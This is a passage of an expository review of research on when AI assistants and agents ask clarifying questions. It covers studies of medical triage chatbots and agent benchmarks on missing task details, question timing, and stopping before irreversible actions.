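In about 60% of the free-text replies to patient-style messages, the model's advice to seek more urgent care depended on a fact it didn't know, such as a glucose reading or whether chest tightness came back. This was true of 34 of the 48 replies in the four emergencies. The models asked the patient at least one direct question in about 37% of all replies. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 52% of its replies and Claude Opus in 17%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts.

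Conditional advice is a branching answer about urgency. Its important advantage over a gate in an emergency is that the patient can act on it without writing back. But as with any branching answer, the patient has to find the right branch. The Oxford participants were poor at choosing among a model's suggestions, even though they weren't frightened or short of breath, as a patient in an emergency may be.

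The advice about ketoacidosis was safer than most because it also told people without a glucose meter what to do, and that instruction was the cautious one. If the reply had said only "go if your glucose is above 250", someone without a meter might have waited until they could find one. Patients also need to be able to check any condition attached to the advice within minutes. They can do that with "go if you can't finish a sentence", but "go if it becomes serious" leaves the judgement to them, as did the question that British surgery staff asked the breathless man who later died.

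Clinicians disagree about when a patient needs to go to an emergency department immediately. The asthma patient without test results could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. Ramaswamy's panel thought this patient should go to the emergency department at once, while the models typically advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. A physician who checked a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought same-day care was appropriate and safe. That was one physician and a small sample, but if doctors disagree about how urgently such patients need care, some of the measured under-triage reflects that disagreement.

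Conditional advice is therefore enough only when the patient can check the condition immediately and the reply sends anyone who can't check it to emergency care. If the first message already describes an emergency, the assistant should tell the person to go to emergency care, without conditions. Neither study involved patients, so they can't show how many would have gone to hospital after reading "get seen today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only its final advice.

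### Vague answers in a waiting room

A chatbot that asks questions also has to notice when the reply isn't good enough. Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, tested this with 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. While waiting to see a doctor, the patients answered questions about their symptoms and medical history. All of them thought they were talking to a chatbot, but some were answering a fixed questionnaire, some were talking to GPT-4, and some were talking to a health professional who typed the messages.

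All three started with the same 15 questions, but GPT-4 and the professional could reword, skip or add to them. The researchers counted an answer as satisfactory if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant.

| | Questionnaire | GPT-4 | Health professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Followed up on unsatisfactory answers | Never | 8 of 37 (22%) | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Satisfactory answers by the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |

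Follow-up questions nearly always worked, but GPT-4 seldom asked them, even though it was prompted to follow up on vague answers. It did worst when answers were unclear, following up on one of 20, while the professional followed up on nine of 15. When a patient said she was taking "the pill", for example, the professional checked that she meant an oral contraceptive and asked how long she had been taking it.

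GPT-4 also tended to treat several complaints as one. A patient reported brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. GPT-4 asked how long both had been going on, accepted "2 years" and moved on, so the doctor would not have known whether the balance problem was old or had begun with the accident. The professional dealt with another patient's complaints one at a time.

Bundled questions also caused trouble. One of the 15 questions asked about tobacco, alcohol and recreational drugs together, and only half of GPT-4's patients gave a satisfactory answer at first. Some may have been reluctant to discuss the subject, but a patient who answers "no" to all three at once may have considered only one.

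The scoring gives every question equal weight, though a good interviewer treats some as more important than others. When a patient with a swollen jaw said that the illnesses in their family were "too many to list", the professional didn't ask for more detail. The researchers scored this as a failure to follow up, but it may have been sensible, since a complete family history might not have changed anything. More than half of the professional's follow-ups came after answers that were already satisfactory, and the study can't show whether the added details helped the doctor.

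The professional followed up on unsatisfactory answers significantly more often than GPT-4 did. With so few patients, though, the only significant difference in final answers was between the questionnaire and the professional. Newer models have also long since replaced GPT-4. The study is still useful to a designer because it distinguishes between an assistant asking its listed questions and getting usable answers.

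### Taking a history before the appointment

Google has tested AMIE, a chatbot that questions patients more thoroughly, at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE keeps a running record of the patient's story, the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Before it gives any diagnoses, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites corrections.

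The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments. Doctors established each final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. AMIE listed that diagnosis for 88 patients and included it in its first three suggestions for 73.

The AMIE study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the questions contributed. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were often accurate early in the conversation, which suggests that some later questions added little. Its uncertainty also fell by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, so a model's growing confidence isn't reliable evidence that it has enough facts.

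Some questions did reveal that the clinic had recorded the wrong complaint. Two patients wanted help with something other than the reason on their chart, one with a pregnancy-related matter and the other with their mental health. The researchers excluded both because the study didn't cover either subject. A form based on the recorded complaint might have contained questions about the wrong problem, as happened with the pregnant woman whose waters had broken.

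AMIE also left out questions about family history in many of the conversations. The doctors who reviewed them considered the omission acceptable in 43 of the 98 cases, and rated AMIE's handling of family history as inadequate in only four.

A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. But the physician once asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another time explained when the patient should seek emergency care. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency treatment, so the study provides little evidence of how AMIE would handle them.

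Of the 114 patients who began, 100 (88%) finished. Most of the others had technical problems or did not follow the study's procedures. The researchers paid patients $25, and later $50, to take part and required a laptop or desktop computer, so an unpaid parent using a phone at night may be much less patient. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list.

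In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the patient's conversation with the chatbot before the appointment. When they had read it, 75% found it helpful, and some said in interviews that they could spend the visit checking the patient's story instead of collecting it. An assistant should not ask questions if nobody will use the answers.

### Randomising the questions

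*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 163 people who had health questions of their own. Participants valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then built Wayfinding AI, an assistant that actively seeks context, and compared it with an ordinary one in a randomised trial. Participants, who didn't know which assistant they were using, rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns.

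Those ratings suggest that questions don't only annoy people, but they don't show that the answers were better. People who have answered questions can be more satisfied and still accept more mistakes.

A much larger trial measured accuracy. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered Fitbit users in the United States a chat about their symptoms and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five versions. All five used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only the instructions differed:

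| Version | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| User-guided | Responded as it normally would to whatever the person chose to say |
| Fixed questions | Worked through a standard medical history |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground in its own words and skipped what was irrelevant |
| Own questions, running list | Chose its own questions and gave possible diagnoses at every turn |
| Own questions, final list | Chose its own questions and gave possible diagnoses only at the end |

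People could report what a health professional had diagnosed, either after the chat or two weeks later. The researchers counted the assistant as right if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. Each of the four versions that asked questions was significantly more accurate than the user-guided one. The two based on a standard history were right 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance.

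Breda and colleagues put the average benefit of asking at 27.57%, but don't make clear whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. The user-guided version was right about 47% of the time if they mean percentage points, or about 59% if they mean a relative increase. Either would be a large improvement from a change in instructions.

Part of the difference may come from the length of the lists. The instructions for the other four versions required five diagnoses, while those for the user-guided version required only a list of possible conditions. A shorter list is less likely to include the right diagnosis.

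The two versions in which the assistant chose its own questions are the most informative for judging a gate. One gave provisional answers along the way, and the other withheld its answer until the end. Both did better than the user-guided version, so an assistant may get much of the benefit of asking without withholding anything. This applies to a list of possible diagnoses, which the assistant can replace with a better one after people have read it. A provisional dose of paracetamol is riskier, because a parent may give it before the next message arrives.

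The way an assistant asks also matters. In one conversation that clinicians rated as poor, a person typed "Fatigue" and the assistant asked a list of questions about how long it had lasted, how bad it was and any other symptoms. The person replied "Headache", and the assistant sent a new list about headaches. The person eventually mentioned having been tired for about a year, and the assistant ended with general advice that included thyroid disorders among many possible causes. The correct diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. In a conversation that clinicians rated highly, the assistant mostly asked one or two things at a time and put the correct diagnosis, a urinary tract infection, first on its list.

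The accuracy figures cover only a small share of the people who signed up. About 40,000 enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those reported a usable diagnosis. The researchers also removed conversations with too little information to assess. They found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar in age, sex and type of illness to the others who completed a conversation, but that comparison did not include people who gave up partway. If the questions led more people to quit than the user-guided chat did, the accuracy comparison would not show it.

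## Asking before an agent starts a long task

An agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks itself, by editing files, running code or sending messages. A user can ignore poor advice from a health chatbot, but an agent may act on a wrong assumption many times before anyone checks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent writing a quarterly report that takes 30 actions to build a table for calendar quarters before finding that the user meant fiscal quarters. One early question would have settled which quarters to use.

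Waiting for a reply also wastes more time than it does in a chat. People often give an agent a long task so that they can do something else. If the agent asks a question ten minutes after they leave, it may sit idle until they return.

### How much performance comes back

*LHAW* measures how much agents lose when a task lacks details and how much they regain by asking. It prepares its tasks in four steps:

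1. A language model splits complete instructions into separate details. It labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or context, and estimates how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The program deletes one or two details, favouring those that are critical and hard to guess.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times, which shows whether they always fail, get varying results or reliably manage without the detail.
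4. The researchers discard any shortened task that is really a different, complete task. "Find all users aged 18 to 34", for example, could become "Find all users".

Agents always failed 121 of the 285 tasks in the final set, got varying results on 94 and reliably completed 70. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed in at least one of three attempts. The three figures in each cell are for full instructions, missing details, and missing details with a simulated user the agent could ask.

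| Model | MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 / 47 / 78 | 62 / 32 / 39 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 / 39 / 71 | 54 / 29 / 35 | 96 / 79 / 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 42 / 74 | 62 / 34 / 40 | 88 / 69 / 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 46 / 72 | 54 / 32 / 37 | 93 / 69 / 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 / 44 / 65 | 69 / 32 / 36 | 87 / 73 / 72 |

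Of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas allows the cleanest comparison because it is the only one with one shortened task for each original. Asking recovered 43% to 67% of the lost performance on MCP-Atlas. GPT-5.2 was the only model to regain its full score on any of the three benchmarks.

Some agents recovered less because they didn't ask. On MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash asked in only half of its runs. But GPT-5.2 asked in 97% and still fell well short of its full score. According to a language model's review of the questions, agents often combined several questions into one, and GPT-5.2 misinterpreted the reply in 30% of the runs where it asked.

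*LHAW* also suggests that early gaps cause further failures once work begins. That is plausible, but the reviewing model found timing problems in at most 4% of any agent's runs with questions. Part of the shortfall may come from how the tasks were chosen. *LHAW* kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once, which would explain the three scores of 100%. It used a similar rule for SWE-Bench Pro, where the models scored 88–96% with full instructions, so a fresh run on MCP-Atlas might not have reached 100% either.

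Agents can ask fewer questions when the user is busy. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions.

### The same test in software repair

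*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to cut 500 reports of real software faults down to vague summaries. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user they had to question.

Asking questions significantly improved every model's results, but no model matched its score with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of that score, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages aren't comparable with the MCP-Atlas range above, which gives shares of the loss rather than of the full score. Sonnet 4 did better than Sonnet 3.5 with full reports, but the two did about equally well when they had to ask, so Sonnet 4's advantage didn't carry over to using replies.

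When asking was optional, most models failed to distinguish the summaries from the full reports. The best result came from Sonnet 4, which asked questions on 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full reports when the prompt strongly encouraged asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question with any prompt.

An agent can also look things up, whereas the paracetamol assistant has to ask for the child's weight. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions and learned almost as much as Qwen did with six. An agent should therefore search for a file before asking where it is.

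### Facts that help and facts that people have

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts matter most. They removed different kinds of information from software fault reports and gave an agent 700 of the incomplete reports. The agent fixed 23.7% of the faults, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

They used Shapley values to divide the credit among the kinds of information. A kind's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the kinds could arrive. In an invented example, an agent fixes 20% of faults with neither the error message nor the software version, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the version and 43% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 16.5. The version's value is 6.5, and the two values add up to the full gain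 of 23 points.

The researchers trained a model to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated how much each kind affected the predictions. They scaled the results into weights that add up to 100%:

| Kind of information | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or where the program crashed | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 18.4% |
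| Version and environment | The version of Python | 16.3% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | The command that triggers it | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | What the program should return | 10.5% |
| External references | Documentation that the agent can't open | 6.5% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide. The weights also measure how strongly each kind predicted success for one agent, not how much supplying it would help another agent.

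A useful question must also be one the user can answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for concrete evidence, a precise value, a small piece of information or something the user could do, such as running a test and sharing the output. Someone who reports a fault can paste an error message, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run.

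They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a separate agent began work. It earned rewards for questions that were answerable, specific to the report, not already answered there and aimed at the kinds of information with the highest weights. On 250 tasks, the agent did as follows:

| Source of the missing information | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
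| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano's questions | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, so its main advantage is that it needed about two fewer questions. Only about 37% of its questions were answerable, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Without the reward for answerability, the agent fixed just 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than when it asked no questions. But the share of answerable questions fell only to 34%, which doesn't fully explain the drop in faults fixed.

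### Research reports built on an assumption

A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three such agents on research questions from three benchmarks. They removed limits such as the place or period from the questions, replaced technical terms with vague ones, and deleted preferences about the answer. They then recorded whether the agents asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing.

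These are the ranges across the three benchmarks when the researchers removed every applicable kind of detail:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

A language model scored each report on how well it met the original, complete request. Average scores fell by 60–65% on one benchmark, 40–45% on another and 26–53% on the third. In one case, the user wanted to know about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

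The researchers found no significant drop in how well citations supported the text for the two agents that cited sources, so a reader could check every reference and still have a report on the wrong subject.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents may notice a gap mainly when the request is especially unclear, so this result doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the study can't show how much asking would have helped.

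### Three policies for when to ask

An agent could ask all its questions at the start, ask about each missing fact when it comes up, or carry on with steps it can undo and ask only before those it can't. None of the studies here compares all three directly, but there is some evidence for each.

For asking at the start, the best evidence comes from Gulati and colleagues. They took 84 *LHAW* tasks, stopped the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts:

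| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | Supplied 10% of the way | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

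On MCP-Atlas, where tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, an agent that learned the goal after the first or second action (10% of the way through) did almost as well as one with full instructions. An agent that learned it halfway through missed most of the benefit.

The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. The software repair results contradict this, because even agents that got the information 90% of the way through did better than those that never got it. Each row comes from only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On the office tasks, agents succeeded too rarely to show any clear effect of timing.

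An agent that asks all its questions at the start may not yet know what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that mostly come to light during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

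Agents left most tasks unfinished even when asking as they reached a gap. With full information, the four models tested completed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks. When they had to ask for missing information, they completed 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the programming tasks. Agents needed the missing information from every gap, so missing one question was enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find them all only about 14% of the time, if the chances were independent. The researchers chose gaps that agents couldn't guess or look up, so ordinary tasks should be easier.

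Agents that decide for themselves when to ask tend to ask late. In 300 office-task sessions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to inspect its environment first, then ask its questions before changing anything. Opus found far more gaps once it could inspect the database, and doing so changes nothing. The agent could then ask its questions in one message while the user is probably still there.

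### Carrying on until a step can't be undone

The main argument for asking only before irreversible steps is that such steps are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 1,000 actions would stop to ask about eight times.

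Anthropic also published data on Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons it stopped were:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
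| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A rule that allowed only the last kind of stop would remove most of these stops, including many that clarify what the user wants. Claude classified the stops itself, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The data don't show whether the questions improved the work.

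In *Proceed Without Asking*, the user elliotmilco objects to a policy of this kind, quoting a paragraph that Claude Code gave as part of its own instructions. The paragraph told the agent to proceed with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. It also said that the user couldn't answer questions during the task, which elliotmilco says was false. An agent should know whether someone is available to answer, since that largely determines how much a question would delay the task.

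A reversible step can also waste a lot of time. The agent with the quarterly report can delete its table, but it can't recover the hours spent on it. In software repair, Gulati and colleagues estimate that agents wasted at most 0.7 actions on average when the missing information came early and 10.4 when it came late. Asking before irreversible steps prevents lasting damage, but the agent still needs to ask about the goal early.

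For the quarterly report, the agent could read the company's files. If they don't show which quarters the user wants, it should ask before building the table. While it waits, it can collect the figures by month, which will probably be useful either way. If the user still hasn't replied when that is done, it can draft a version using calendar quarters, label the assumption at the top and keep the monthly figures so it can switch quickly. It should not email the report to the board until the user confirms which quarters to use.
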